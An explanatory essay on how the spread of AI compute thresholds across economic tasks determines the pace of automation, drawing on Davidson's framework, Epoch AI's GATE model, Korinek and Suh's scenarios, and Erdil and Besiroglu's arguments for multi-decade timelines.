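# The spread of compute thresholds across tasks and the case for gradual automation

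## Tasks, effective compute and what a compute threshold is

Compute thresholds are a way to forecast which tasks artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to do, and in what order. On this view, every task in the economy requires a certain amount of computation before AI can do it, and that amount varies by many orders of magnitude between tasks. Adding up numbers in a spreadsheet takes almost no computation, while steering a two-legged body over uneven ground takes a great deal, even though people do it without thinking. If tasks differ this much, AI will take over work piece by piece as computation grows, and no single level of computation will separate a weak system from one that can do everything.

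The two examples come from *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024), a paper on how output and wages change as AI approaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to do every task people can do. A task's compute threshold is the amount of training computation, adjusted for software quality, at which AI becomes able to do that task. The spread of thresholds is the distance between the lowest and highest thresholds.

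### Why economists count tasks

Jobs are too coarse a unit for forecasting automation, because a forecast about whole jobs would miss nearly all the automation that happens before a job's last task is automated. O\*NET, a database of American occupations, lists teaching the theories and methods of economics as one task of an economist. Korinek and Suh break that task into much smaller ones: recalling theories, preparing slides, making sense of a student's question, grading problem sets, and reading the expressions on students' faces. Software might grade problem sets long before it could notice that many students are lost. Brynjolfsson found in 2018 that most occupations contained some tasks suited to machine learning, but few consisted only of such tasks (cited in Davidson (2023), *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*).

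Economists had built growth models on this basis well before modern AI. Zeira (1998), in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, modelled inventions that reduce the labour a producer needs but increase the capital. Only highly productive countries adopt them, because where wages are low a worker remains cheaper than the machine. A machine that can do a task may therefore go unused. Acemoglu and Restrepo extended the approach by adding the creation of new tasks in which people have the advantage. Korinek and Suh keep the assumption these models share, that people can do every task and machines can do only those that current technology can automate.

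It is hard to say what fraction of "all tasks" AI can do, because new tasks keep appearing. Korinek and Suh reply that the list is stable if the tasks are small enough. Writing prompts for chatbots is a new job task, but its parts (deciding what one wants, writing a request, reading the result, judging it) are old. This definition works in theory, but it makes thresholds harder to measure, because employers pay wages for jobs and there are no listed prices for acts as small as judging a paragraph.

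Davidson weights each task by its economic value in 2020, because a simple count would give a trivial chore the same weight as a major industry. If an economy spends $70 on driving and $30 on nine other tasks combined, an AI that can only drive does one task in ten, but its automated share is 70%. Davidson keeps the weights fixed because people spend a smaller part of their income on a task once AI makes it cheap. If the weights followed current spending, the automated share could fall while AI improved.

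Davidson counts only cognitive tasks, but he defines them broadly as any part of work that someone could in principle do remotely or that the human brain does. This includes a plumber's visual judgement but not the turning of the wrench. Fully automating cognitive work in this sense would still leave people with physical work to do. On his rough figures, the world economy is worth about $100 trillion a year and half of that goes to labour, so AI able to take over a fifth of the work could add something like $10 trillion a year.

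### Counting computation

Physical compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) performed, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with decimal points. This count alone is a poor measure of progress, because better algorithms get the same result from fewer operations. Effective compute corrects for this by multiplying physical compute by the efficiency of the software that uses it.

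Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, using software that gets ten times as much out of each operation as 2020 software did. The run counts as 10²⁷ effective FLOP, as if the company had used 2020 software and ten times as many chips. Davidson uses the same ratio to illustrate the software of 2025.

Forecasters measure effective compute in orders of magnitude (OOMs), each a factor of ten. Davidson treats the effective compute of the largest training run as the product of the money spent on it, the FLOP each dollar buys, and the efficiency of the software. If spending rises tenfold, each dollar buys ten times as much FLOP, and software becomes a hundred times more efficient, effective compute rises by a factor of 10,000, or four OOMs. An increase in any factor raises the total in the same way, so AI can cross a threshold through better software alone, without any new chips.

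Software improvements add a lot of effective compute. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025), which describes a model by the research institute Epoch AI linking AI investment to automation and growth, cites estimates that the computation needed for a given result halves every 8 to 16 months. At one halving a year, software alone adds an OOM roughly every three years and four months. Using a single rate is a simplification, since some improvements help more at large scale than at small.

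Effective FLOP are also measured relative to the software of a base year, which differs between forecasts. Davidson uses the software of 2020. *GATE* sets software efficiency to one at the start of 2025, so its unit is larger, by about an OOM if Davidson's illustrative ratio is right. Davidson's best guess for AI that can do all cognitive tasks is 10³⁶ effective FLOP, and the default in *GATE* for all tasks is about 3 × 10³⁶. These figures aren't directly comparable because they use different units and cover different sets of tasks.

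### Training, running and "readily"

A developer uses compute first to train a model and then to run it. The amount of training compute is fixed, however many copies of the finished model are later run. Inference compute grows with use, because every answer requires more of it. Thresholds refer to training compute because training largely determines which tasks a model can do at all, while inference compute mainly determines how many copies can work at once.

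Extra inference compute can partly replace training compute, because a model that can spend longer on a problem often performs like a bigger one. Davidson reports an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and choosing the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. With the default settings of *GATE*, two OOMs of extra inference can replace one OOM of training, so a model trained on 10³⁰ effective FLOP and run with 100 times the usual inference can do what would otherwise take 10³¹. This substitution has a limit, which GATE sets by default at 100,000 times the usual inference, equivalent to two and a half OOMs of training. A compute threshold is therefore more like a range than a single value. A range of two and a half OOMs matters a great deal if the easiest and hardest tasks are only two OOMs apart, but hardly at all if they are ten apart.

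Harder tasks probably also take more compute to run. The calibration in GATE uses a 1994 neural network to estimate that a year of reading printed characters, one of the first tasks that machines took over, takes about 10¹⁵ FLOP. For the hardest tasks, it uses an estimate of the computation in a human brain and gets 10²⁴ FLOP, nine OOMs more. Both figures are uncertain by two OOMs in either direction. Korinek and Suh order tasks by the computation a machine needs to execute them, whereas Davidson orders them by the computation needed to train a system that can do them. The two orders may differ, since a skill could take a lot of compute to learn but little to use.

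Davidson counts AI as able to perform a task if it can do so "readily", which means that organisations would profit from doing the engineering and changing the workflows that the task requires, and could finish within a year if they made this a priority. They need not actually do so. This condition is stricter than a laboratory demonstration but looser than actual use throughout the economy, since firms may be slow to adopt AI for reasons unrelated to the technology. Davidson also distinguishes performing a task from automating it, which requires enough inference compute to replace everyone now doing that task.

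An insurer's AI might be able to draft every letter about a claim, but only after the firm had spent three years rebuilding its records. By Davidson's test, that AI cannot yet readily do the task. A more capable system that could work with the old records as a new employee would might pass. Requiring that AI can "readily" do a task therefore raises the thresholds of some tasks that would otherwise have low ones, bringing them closer to those of the hard tasks. Davidson gives this as a reason to expect a narrower spread. Estimates of the spread also depend partly on how hard it is to reorganise offices.

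### From one requirement to many

Forecasting AI from computation began with comparisons between machines and brains. In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the part of the brain that handles sight had 1.6 million times the computing power of the machine vision of his day. Closing that gap would take a little over twenty doublings, or about forty years at one doubling every two years. *GATE* counts the implied date, 2016, as a success. Moravec's predictions for AGI were less consistent. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a forecasting model with a short history of its predecessors, he predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 that it would arrive in 2040.

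Moravec also observed that seeing and moving feel easy to people because the brain devotes so much tissue to them, while arithmetic feels hard to them but is trivial for a machine. He pictured human abilities as a landscape, with arithmetic and chess low down and science and art on the heights, and AI as water rising over it. Each ability has its own height in this landscape, but his forecasts of AGI relied on one number, the computing power of a brain.

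Like earlier forecasts, Ajeya Cotra's report on "biological anchors" (2020) used a single compute requirement, though it gave a wide distribution for its value. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a system comparable to a brain, rather than to run one as earlier forecasters had, and she converted expected progress in algorithms into effective compute. Her median date for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world profoundly, was 2050.

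Davidson took Cotra's figure as the top of a range and estimated how much less compute would be enough for part of the work. His best guess was 10³² effective FLOP for a fifth of cognitive tasks and 10³⁶ for all of them. He called this difference of four OOMs the effective FLOP gap, and thought anything from one to eight OOMs was plausible. Korinek and Suh used a full distribution of tasks by the compute they require and allowed for the possibility that it has no upper limit, in which case some work always remains for people. GATE (2025) combined a range like Davidson's with a model of investment. Its own "FLOP gap" runs from the onset of automation to the last task. Later in 2025, *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* similarly modified the economist Pascual Restrepo's growth model, replacing a single automation cost for all types of task with separate costs for cognitive and physical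 tasks.

### Not knowing the threshold, and having many

Cotra's wide distribution and Davidson's wide gap can look alike on a chart, and people often confuse them. Two imaginary forecasters illustrate the difference. Both work with the ten OOMs from 10²⁸ to 10³⁸ effective FLOP and expect effective compute to grow by one OOM a year.

The first believes all tasks share one threshold but does not know where it is, so she gives each of the ten OOMs a 10% chance of containing it. The second believes he knows every threshold, and that each OOM contains the thresholds for a tenth of the economy's work, by value.

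| Effective compute reached | First forecaster: chance that AI can do all tasks | First forecaster: share of tasks AI can do | Second forecaster: share of tasks AI can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁸ | 0% | none | 0% |
| 10³¹ | 30% | none or all | 30% |
| 10³³ | 50% | none or all | 50% |
| 10³⁶ | 80% | none or all | 80% |
| 10³⁸ | 100% | all | 100% |

Both would draw a straight line rising over ten years, but hers shows the probability that the jump to full automation has happened, while his shows how much work AI has taken over. In her world, AI can do nothing of economic value until, on some day she cannot predict, it can do everything. She is uncertain about the date within the decade, but the jump is sudden whenever it comes. In his world, AI has visibly taken over half the work after five years.

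They would also learn different things if compute reached 10³³ and AI still could not do a single task. She would move her remaining probability onto the five OOMs that are left, at 20% each, and would have no other sign of how close the threshold is. He would have to give up his theory, which predicted a half-automated economy at that point. Partial automation is therefore good evidence against a single threshold, but a wide range of forecast dates is not evidence against one. Averages over many simulated futures can mislead for the same reason. If every simulation contains a sudden jump, each at a different date, the average still rises smoothly.

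Serious forecasts include both uncertainty about the compute required for full automation and a spread in requirements across tasks. In *GATE*, the requirement for automating all tasks can lie anywhere from 10³³ to 10⁴¹ effective FLOP, an eight-OOM range of uncertainty based on Cotra's distribution. The spread across tasks is a separate setting. By default, it equals 55% of the distance, in OOMs, from the largest training run at the start of 2025 to the full-automation requirement. That is about six OOMs for the central requirement, four for the lowest and more than eight for the highest. Davidson also links the spread to the full-automation requirement. If full automation of cognitive work is only three OOMs beyond systems that can do almost none of it, the spread cannot exceed three OOMs.

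If compute thresholds really are spread out across tasks, automation will proceed gradually as compute increases. How many years it takes depends on how fast compute grows. The second forecaster's ten orders of magnitude (OOMs) would take a decade at one OOM a year, or a little over three years at three OOMs a year. Davidson adds that capabilities might not rise smoothly with effective compute, in which case AI could cross even a wide gap quickly.

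## How a spread of thresholds turns into a pace of automation

The pace of automation depends on how many tasks have thresholds just above the compute AI developers have already reached, and on how fast that compute grows. A forecaster who knew both could work out the share of tasks automated by any year.

### The formula for the automated share

Suppose someone lists every task from the lowest threshold to the highest and weights each by its economic value. Let F(x) be the share of the total value that comes from tasks with thresholds below 10ˣ effective FLOP. If 10³² effective FLOP is enough for a fifth of the work, then F(32) is 20%. With E(t) standing for the effective compute of the largest training run at time t, the automated share A(t) is

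A(t) = F(log₁₀ E(t))

The logarithm converts compute into OOMs. The yearly rise in the automated share is then the density of tasks at the current level of compute, multiplied by the OOMs gained that year:

yearly rise in A(t) ≈ f(log₁₀ E(t)) × g(t)

The automated share of tasks rises by f(x) × g(t) a year, where f(x) is the share of tasks with thresholds in each order of magnitude (OOM) around the current level of effective compute, x, and g(t) is the growth of effective compute in OOMs a year. If the next OOM contains the thresholds for 10% of tasks and compute grows by half an OOM a year, the automated share rises by five percentage points a year. Doubling either number doubles the pace. A jump of 20 points in one year could therefore mean that compute grew at its usual rate through a range with many thresholds, or that a boom in data centres made it grow unusually fast through a range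 with few.

Korinek and Suh build their model in the same way. An "automation index" measures the complexity of the hardest task machines can do, and it grows exponentially, so its logarithm rises in a straight line. In this model, only a different F can produce a different pattern of automation. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) also uses a steadily growing index and treats the distribution of task complexity as the key difference between its scenarios.

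The formula assumes that F stays the same over time, but new tasks could change it. In comments published by Epoch AI, a reviewer of the GATE model gave the example of people taking part in trials of AI-developed drugs. If such tasks had high thresholds and made up a growing part of the economy, the automated share could fall even while compute grew.

### How GATE draws the curve

*GATE* uses a simple version of F, in which the automated share stays flat until compute reaches an onset level, then rises by the same amount with each OOM until it reaches 100%. Three numbers determine the curve: the initial share A₀, the effective compute T required to automate all tasks, and the FLOP gap Δ, which is the number of OOMs between the onset and T.

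| Effective compute | Automated share |
|---|---|
| Δ OOMs or more below T | A₀ |
| n OOMs past the onset | A₀ + (1 − A₀) × n/Δ |
| T or more | 100% |

Users of the model set Δ as a fraction of the distance to T, along with the other starting values.

| Parameter | Default | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Initial share, A₀ | 10% | 5% to 20% |
| Full-automation requirement, T (effective FLOP) | about 3 × 10³⁶ | 10³³ to 10⁴¹ |
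| FLOP gap as a fraction of the distance to T | 0.55 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| Largest training run at the start of 2025 (effective FLOP) | 5 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ |

With the defaults, Δ is 5.9 of the 10.8 OOMs between the largest run and T, which puts the onset at roughly 4 × 10³⁰ effective FLOP. Each OOM after that adds about 15 percentage points. The paper gives the fraction as 0.55 in its table and 0.52 in the explanation underneath, which changes Δ by about a third of an OOM. Combining the ends of the ranges for T and the fraction gives values of Δ from about three to about twelve OOMs.

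*GATE*'s initial 10% share of automated tasks comes mainly from spending on compute, which had reached about 0.1% of world output by the 2000s. In the model's equations, that much spending implies that computers do about a tenth of tasks. Korinek and Suh start from 61% because they count work done by any kind of capital. They choose that figure to match labour's 66% share of income, so, like *GATE*'s 10%, it is not an estimate of what today's AI can do.

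Epoch AI chose the default fraction by judgement and, in its documentation of the model, calls the evidence for it weak. It draws on other studies to say that AI could automate a substantial amount of work within about a decade, during which compute would grow by five orders of magnitude (OOMs) on current trends. This puts the onset near 10³⁰·⁵. The low end of the range assumes that two OOMs could take AI from an insignificant share of the economy to half of it, and the high end assumes that automation starts to rise after only two more OOMs.

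These gaps begin at an automated share of 10%, whereas Davidson's begins at 20%. On the default line, the automated share reaches 20% about two-thirds of an OOM after the onset, which leaves 5.3 OOMs to full automation. Davidson's corresponding figure is four OOMs, though it covers only cognitive tasks.

A wider gap doesn't necessarily delay full automation. Suppose effective compute grows by half an OOM a year from the start of 2025 and T stays at its default. Full automation then comes after about 22 years whatever the gap, but the rise begins after 13 years with a fraction of 0.4 and after about four years with a fraction of 0.8. Widening the gap in this case makes automation start earlier without changing when it finishes. If the onset were fixed instead, widening the gap would delay the last tasks. Two people who agree that tasks differ widely may therefore disagree by a decade about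 when full automation will come.

Epoch AI lists T, the gap fraction, and the returns to hardware and software research among the parameters that matter most to the model's results. The straight slope matters too, but the modellers chose it for convenience and could have used any other curve. The model doesn't specify which tasks are automated first. A given point on the slope could represent legal drafting or fruit picking, and the model includes no separate obstacle for work that needs a robot.

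### How long the crossing takes

If compute grows steadily, the time between the first threshold and the last is the width of the spread divided by the growth rate. At half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year, a spread of four OOMs takes eight years to cross, and ten OOMs take 20. At about 1.1 OOMs a year, ten OOMs take about nine years. The slower rate matches Epoch AI's figure of five OOMs a decade. The faster rate is close to what results if training compute doubles every six months and software efficiency doubles every eight months.

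Growth may also slow partway through. Suppose effective compute grows by 1.1 OOMs a year for four years and by 0.3 OOMs a year after that. The first four years cover 4.4 OOMs of a ten-OOM spread, and the other 5.6 take almost 19 years, so the whole crossing takes about 23 years.

| Width of the spread | 0.3 OOMs a year | 0.5 OOMs a year | 1.1 OOMs a year | 1.1 for four years, then 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
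| 4 OOMs | 13 years | 8 years | 4 years | 4 years |
| 6 OOMs | 20 years | 12 years | 5 years | 9 years |
| 10 OOMs | 33 years | 20 years | 9 years | 23 years |

A wide spread produces decades of gradual automation only if compute growth is slow or slows down. Even a gap of twelve OOMs, the widest that *GATE*'s ranges allow, would take 11 years to cross at 1.1 OOMs a year. For the transition to last 20 years, growth has to average at most 0.5 OOMs a year if the gap is ten OOMs, and at most 0.2 if it is four.

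The timing of the slowdown also matters. In the last column of the table, AI crosses the four-OOM spread before growth falls, so the slowdown makes no difference. If growth had already fallen to 0.3 OOMs per year by the time AI reached the first threshold, the same four OOMs would take 13 years. Someone who expects compute growth to slow around 2030, say, still needs to know how much of the spread AI will have crossed by then.

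In *GATE*, software progress slows as efficiency approaches a ceiling, set by default at 10,000 times its level at the start of 2025. Growth falls in proportion to the OOMs that remain below the ceiling, so after a hundredfold improvement, software improves half as fast as it otherwise would. Automation speeds up progress in the model by raising output, which pays for more chips and research. The fixed rates in the table leave out both effects.

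### Why the shape matters as well as the width

The width of a spread gives the time between automating the first task and the last, but not the pace in between. The next table shows four spreads that each cover ten OOMs but produce very different paths of automation when effective compute grows by one OOM a year.

In the even spread, each OOM contains a tenth of the tasks. The bell-shaped spread is centred on the fifth OOM, with a standard deviation of one and two-thirds OOMs. In the clustered spread, the fourth OOM contains 55% of the tasks and each of the other nine contains 5%. In the last spread, most tasks have low thresholds, but a few hard tasks have thresholds that extend to the top of the range.

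| | Even | Bell-shaped | Clustered | Long upper tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated share after 2 years | 20% | 3% | 10% | 49% |
| After 4 years | 40% | 27% | 70% | 78% |
| After 6 years | 60% | 73% | 80% | 94% |
| After 8 years | 80% | 97% | 90% | 99% |
| After 10 years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Time from 20% to 90% | 7 years | 3.5 years | 4.9 years | 4.6 years |
| Time from 90% to 100% | 1 year | 2.9 years | 2 years | 4.6 years |

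The clustered spread gives the sharpest burst, with more than half of all tasks automated in a single year. The bell-shaped spread gives a broader burst, with nearly four-fifths of tasks automated between the third year and the seventh. With a long upper tail, automation is fastest at the start and slow at the end, and the last 10% of tasks take as long to automate as it took to get from 20% to 90%.

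A slowdown in compute growth would delay more of the automation under some of these shapes than under others, because they differ in how much work is automated before the slowdown. In the earlier case, where growth drops from 1.1 to 0.3 OOMs a year after four years, the automated share at the time of the drop would be 82% with the long upper tail, 72% with the cluster, 44% with the even spread and 36% with the bell shape.

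Korinek and Suh use three of the possible shapes. In their two scenarios that end in AGI, once machines have crossed a fraction x of the range, the share of tasks automated is 1 − (1 − x)ᵝ. They set β to one, which spreads tasks evenly, and assume the crossing takes either 20 years or five, the limits of an estimate that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023. A β of three gives the long upper tail in the table above. A β below one would crowd the thresholds towards the top, so automation would speed up until the end.

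Korinek and Suh's "business-as-usual" scenario has no highest threshold, because each OOM of compute automates the same fraction of the remaining tasks and some always remain. They set the rate at 1% of the remaining tasks a year. Starting with 61% of tasks automated, reaching 80% would take 67 years. That is plausible as an account of how machines in general have taken over work, but it's hard to believe as a spread of compute thresholds. At half an OOM a year, 67 years is about 34 OOMs. The highest physical and software limits that *GATE* considers would allow only about 28 OOMs of growth beyond the largest training run of early 2025, even if a single run used a full year of the world's computation. Either each OOM automates far more than this scenario supposes, or something other than compute keeps people doing the remaining tasks.

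The third shape combines the other two. AI quickly automates a large group of tasks, but an endless tail remains, for legal, cultural or other reasons. Suppose half of the tasks have evenly spread thresholds that AI crosses in five years, and the other half form a tail that shrinks by 1% a year. AI could do 52% of the tasks after five years and only 70% after fifty. Observers who saw only the first five years could easily mistake them for the start of full automation.

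*GATE* has an optional module for that problem, which gives investors several possible curves that match up to a certain point, after which some go flat. An investor who thinks there is an even chance that AI will stop at half of all tasks learns nothing about whether it will until AI passes the halfway mark. The early slope therefore gives little information about the upper tail, unless there is an independent reason to think the two are similar.

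Davidson's model relies on such a resemblance. According to *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, a summary of his report, he interpolates between his thresholds for 20% and 100% of cognitive tasks. With his four-OOM gap, the model's code puts the threshold for 50% of tasks 1.7 OOMs above the one for 20%. The remaining half of the tasks takes 2.3 OOMs, so automation speeds up slightly towards the end, and his curve has no long upper tail.

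The same code extends the pattern below 20%. Suppose new evidence raises the requirement for full automation from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ effective FLOP and leaves the 20% mark at 10³². The threshold for the first 5% of tasks then falls by about an order of magnitude, so in the model, early automation comes sooner because the last tasks are harder. This makes sense if tasks that lie far apart at the top of the range also lie far apart at the bottom, but learning only that the hardest tasks are harder is no reason to expect the first tasks to be automated sooner.

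### Thresholds with blurred edges

The calculations so far have treated each threshold as a single point, although extra inference compute can partly replace training compute. *GATE* sets the price of that substitution through a task's running cost, the inference compute needed to match one human worker on the task for a year:

running cost = (threshold ÷ largest training run)ᵐ × minimum running cost

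The first factor never falls below one, so a model trained well past the threshold needs only the minimum compute to run. With the exponent m at its default of two, each missing order of magnitude of training compute multiplies the compute needed to run the model by a hundred, up to the limit of two and a half orders of magnitude.

Under the default settings, a task with a threshold of 10³³ effective FLOP needs a minimum of about 10¹⁹ effective FLOP a year to run. The last column of the next table assumes that all the inference compute in the model at the start of 2025, 10²⁸ effective FLOP a year, goes to this one task. A "digital worker" is enough AI to replace one person.

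| Largest training run (effective FLOP) | Running cost of one digital worker (effective FLOP a year) | Digital workers available |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ | AI cannot do the task | 0 |
| 10³¹ | 10²³ | 100,000 |
| 10³² | 10²¹ | 10 million |
| 10³³ | 10¹⁹ | 1 billion |
| 10³⁴ | 10¹⁹ | 1 billion |

The extra inference makes every task above the initial 10% possible two and a half OOMs earlier than its threshold suggests. At half an OOM a year, AI can do each of these tasks five years sooner, and the time between the first and the last stays the same. Each task then goes through a period in which AI can do it, but only expensively. That period also lasts five years at half an OOM a year, or a little over two years at 1.1 OOMs a year. Even if all tasks shared one threshold, AI would still take over the work in stages as running costs fell.

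The amount of training compute that extra inference can make up for is very uncertain. *GATE* allows m to range from one to four, and the largest useful increase in inference to range from a thousandfold to ten-millionfold. Inference could therefore make up for as little as three-quarters of an OOM of training, which hardly matters, or as much as seven OOMs, which is more than the whole default gap.

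The minimum compute needed to run a task also rises with difficulty, and the model spreads this rise of nine orders of magnitude evenly over the list of tasks. Between the onset and full automation, the training requirement rises by about six orders of magnitude and the minimum compute for running a task by about eight. If 10²⁸ effective FLOP a year went to the hardest task, it could support only 10,000 digital workers, even with no penalty for using an AI model that was too small.

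AI would be able to do the last tasks before there is enough compute to replace the people doing them, but the delay seems short under the default numbers, provided that inference compute grows as fast as training compute. When AI first becomes able to do the hardest task, using as much inference compute per worker as the model allows, the world's inference compute could run about 20 million digital workers on it, compared with the model's human labour force of 3.6 billion. After one more OOM of training compute, the number would be 20 billion, because there would be ten times as much inference compute and each worker would need a hundredth as much.

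The hundredfold saving assumes that larger models do hard tasks with much less inference. The reviewer whose comments Epoch AI published asked for a justification, since the largest models generally cost the most to run per token (the small unit of text that a language model processes). A larger model could still be cheaper for a whole task if it needed fewer tokens. If m were one instead of two, an extra OOM of training would give a tenfold saving, and the number of digital workers would grow a hundredfold per OOM instead of a thousandfold.

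## The case that the last tasks fall decades after the first

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who both worked on *GATE*, think AI will eventually do every task people do, but that this will take decades. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil 2025) gives a median of about 20 years until remote work is fully automated, and a 30% chance that it happens within ten. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel the same month, April 2025, Erdil said he expected full automation around 2045, and that he meant literally everything people can do remotely. Besiroglu's forecast was five years, or 20%, shorter, which puts his date at about 2040. AI was already doing some remote work in 2025, so if Erdil's date is right, the last remote tasks will be automated at least two decades after the first.

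Both men had just left Epoch AI to found Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers and hopes to make it possible to automate all valuable work. Their forecasts are long even though they are trying to bring the date forward.

Erdil's forecast had already shortened a lot. In *AI Timelines*, a written debate from November 2023, he gave a median of 40 years for AI able to do 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote, while Cotra gave 13 years and Kokotajlo gave 4. By March 2025, when he and Barnett compared their views in the podcast *Disagreements on AGI Timelines*, he had cut his figure to about 30 years. AI companies' revenue had grown faster than he expected, but AI's ability to carry out long plans had not. A month later, his median for nearly the same milestone was 20 years. A ten-year change in a month suggests that either figure could easily be wrong by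 a decade.

Neither man appears to have given a newer date as of October 2026. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts both men's forecasts up to April 2026. Its text names Besiroglu as an exception to the general shortening of forecasts between 2023 and 2025, and mentions no revision by either man in 2026.

Erdil's case rests partly on Nvidia's revenue, which would match the world's wage bill for remote work in seven or eight years if it stayed on its past exponential trend. Erdil argues that growth this fast usually slows down. The other arguments are about how much compute AI needs to gain the abilities it still lacks, why some abilities need more than others, and what AI costs to run once it has them.

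### Counting capabilities

By 2025 the largest training runs used nine or ten orders of magnitude more compute than AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012. Besiroglu counts about three large new capabilities over that period, or roughly one for every three orders of magnitude: playing complex games such as Go and Dota, using language, and abstract reasoning, which includes coding and mathematics.

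He then lists three abilities AI still lacked for remote work: staying coherent over very long tasks, acting with much autonomy, and combining text, images and other inputs as fully as a person does. If each needs three OOMs of scaling, together they need nine. Besiroglu thought only three or four OOMs were left before data centres, power plants and chip factories took up a sizeable share of world output. Fast scaling would then deliver about one of these abilities, and the others would have to wait for slower growth.

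He gave no growth rate for that later period, but a rough calculation shows how the argument can lead to a date in the 2040s. Training compute grew by nine or ten OOMs in the 13 years after AlexNet, or about 0.75 OOMs a year. Suppose it keeps that pace for another 3.5 OOMs and then slows to 0.3 OOMs a year. The table gives the time from 2025 until AI has every missing capability.

| Missing capabilities | If each needs 3 OOMs | If each needs 1.5 OOMs |
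|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 years | 2 years |
| 2 | 13 years | 4 years |
| 3 | 23 years | 8 years |
| 5 | 43 years | 18 years |

If three capabilities each require three orders of magnitude more compute, reaching all of them takes 23 years in total, which is close to Erdil's date. But small changes to the number of capabilities change the estimate by decades, and nobody has a rule for what counts as one capability.

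Erdil himself gave a longer list of past gains in *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025), which discussed a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and could not do. The table did not include question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming or mathematics. Those five and game-playing make six new capabilities since AlexNet, or one for every 1.6 OOMs. At that rate, the wait for the three still to come drops from 23 years to about nine.

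But anyone who divides past progress that finely should divide the missing abilities just as finely. "Autonomy" could be split into noticing a mistake, changing a plan and knowing when to ask for help. Doubling the length of both lists doesn't change the answer, which depends only on the ratio between them. Besiroglu's count therefore amounts to a judgement that AI in 2025 was about halfway, in OOMs, from AlexNet to full automation of remote work. That judgement may be right, but the count adds little evidence for it.

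It is also unclear why each new capability should take the same amount of compute. Patel raised an argument he credited to Leopold Aschenbrenner, that existing models are already a kind of early AGI held back by how developers train and use them. Patel said that turning a language model into a chatbot took about 1% more compute, and that teaching models to reason took a similarly small share. Teaching them to work independently on a computer might also take little extra compute.

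Besiroglu replied that reasoning seems to take few resources only in hindsight. A team attempting it in 2015 would have needed tens of thousands of chips, trillions of words of text, and ways to make a large model run fast enough to be useful. He also pointed out that someone could have called AlphaZero, the system that taught itself chess and Go, a small AGI that only needed training on text, but that training would not have made it an AGI.

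His reply explains why reaching reasoning from 2015 took so much compute. The forecast depends on how much more compute it takes to reach autonomy from 2025, when developers already had the chips, the text and the trained models. The next capability could take a fraction of an OOM if it builds on that base with as little additional compute as reasoning did. But if it needs a new kind of training, as AlphaZero's successors did, three OOMs might not be enough. Three past examples are too few to show which is more likely.

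A month after the interview, *How to fully automate software engineering* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) attributed the narrowness of AI agents mainly to a lack of data, an explanation that fits poorly with counting OOMs at all. Developers train agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a grader scores the results, but the practice environments were crude. Many couldn't involve several agents at once, and graders were poor at judging whether code would be easy to maintain. The essay compares this with training GPT-4 on the text that existed in 1980, which would have been far too little however much compute was available.

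If data is the main shortage, AI could gain the missing abilities as fast as companies can build realistic environments, with only modest growth in compute. It could also fail to gain them even with many orders of magnitude more compute. Mechanize has a commercial interest in this explanation because it sells such environments, but the explanation could still be right.

The count also covers only physical compute, whereas compute thresholds include software. If software efficiency has doubled every year, each past capability took about 4.3 OOMs of effective compute instead of three. Software would also keep adding 0.3 OOMs a year after chip spending slowed. Including software throughout shortens the wait in the 23-year case to about 18 years. Erdil doubts that software would keep up its pace after a slowdown in chips, because many improvements take large experiments to discover and work only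 in large models.

### Why some tasks need more compute

The count doesn't explain why some abilities would come before others. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) draws an explanation from Moravec's paradox, the pattern in which skills that feel easy to people are hard to build into machines. Moravec attributed this pattern to older skills having had longer to evolve. Erdil accepts part of this but adds an account of what evolution could have improved.

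The argument begins with how much computing a brain does. A brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, each firing between one and 100 times a second. If each firing is worth about one operation, the brain performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, similar to one H100, an Nvidia AI chip. A person has lived about a billion seconds by age 30, so a brain's "training" takes 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP. The largest AI training runs passed 10²⁴ FLOP around 2023, and language models are trained on far more data than anyone could take in over a lifetime. Erdil concludes that the brain must have a better algorithm for the tasks people still do better.

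Evolution could not have supplied this advantage by encoding knowledge in the genome, because the genome is too small. At one byte per synapse, the brain's connections hold about 100 terabytes of information, 250,000 times more than the human genome, which Erdil puts at around 400 megabytes. Erdil calls this limit the genome information bottleneck. Genes have room to specify the brain's layout, its way of learning and some basic instincts, but not the strength of each connection, so each person has to acquire the rest by learning.

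That learner should be most efficient at skills that are both old and important for survival and reproduction. Seeing and moving meet both conditions, while abstract reasoning is too recent. Basic communication is old, but being good at it brought little benefit while the rest of the species was bad at it, so selection for it was weak until human culture took off. AI can make up for a weaker algorithm with more compute or more data. A task should therefore have a high compute threshold if it relies on skills that evolved over a long time under strong selection and good training data is scarce.

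Erdil used this in December 2024 to predict an order of automation.

| Kind of work | Erdil's expectation | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | Early | Recent skill, plenty of data |
| Abstract reasoning in mathematics and science, including AI research | Early | Recent skill; people can create the missing data |
| Novels, music and digital art | Early | Recent skills, plenty of data |
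| Remote parts of senior management | AI makes managers much more productive but does not replace them | Recent skill, but little data, and social and legal reasons to keep people in charge |
| Car repair, plumbing and surgery | Late | Perception and dexterity |

The order depends on more than whether a job is done in person. Teachers and pharmacists usually work in person, but Erdil places them apart from plumbers because teaching and pharmacy work need little dexterity.

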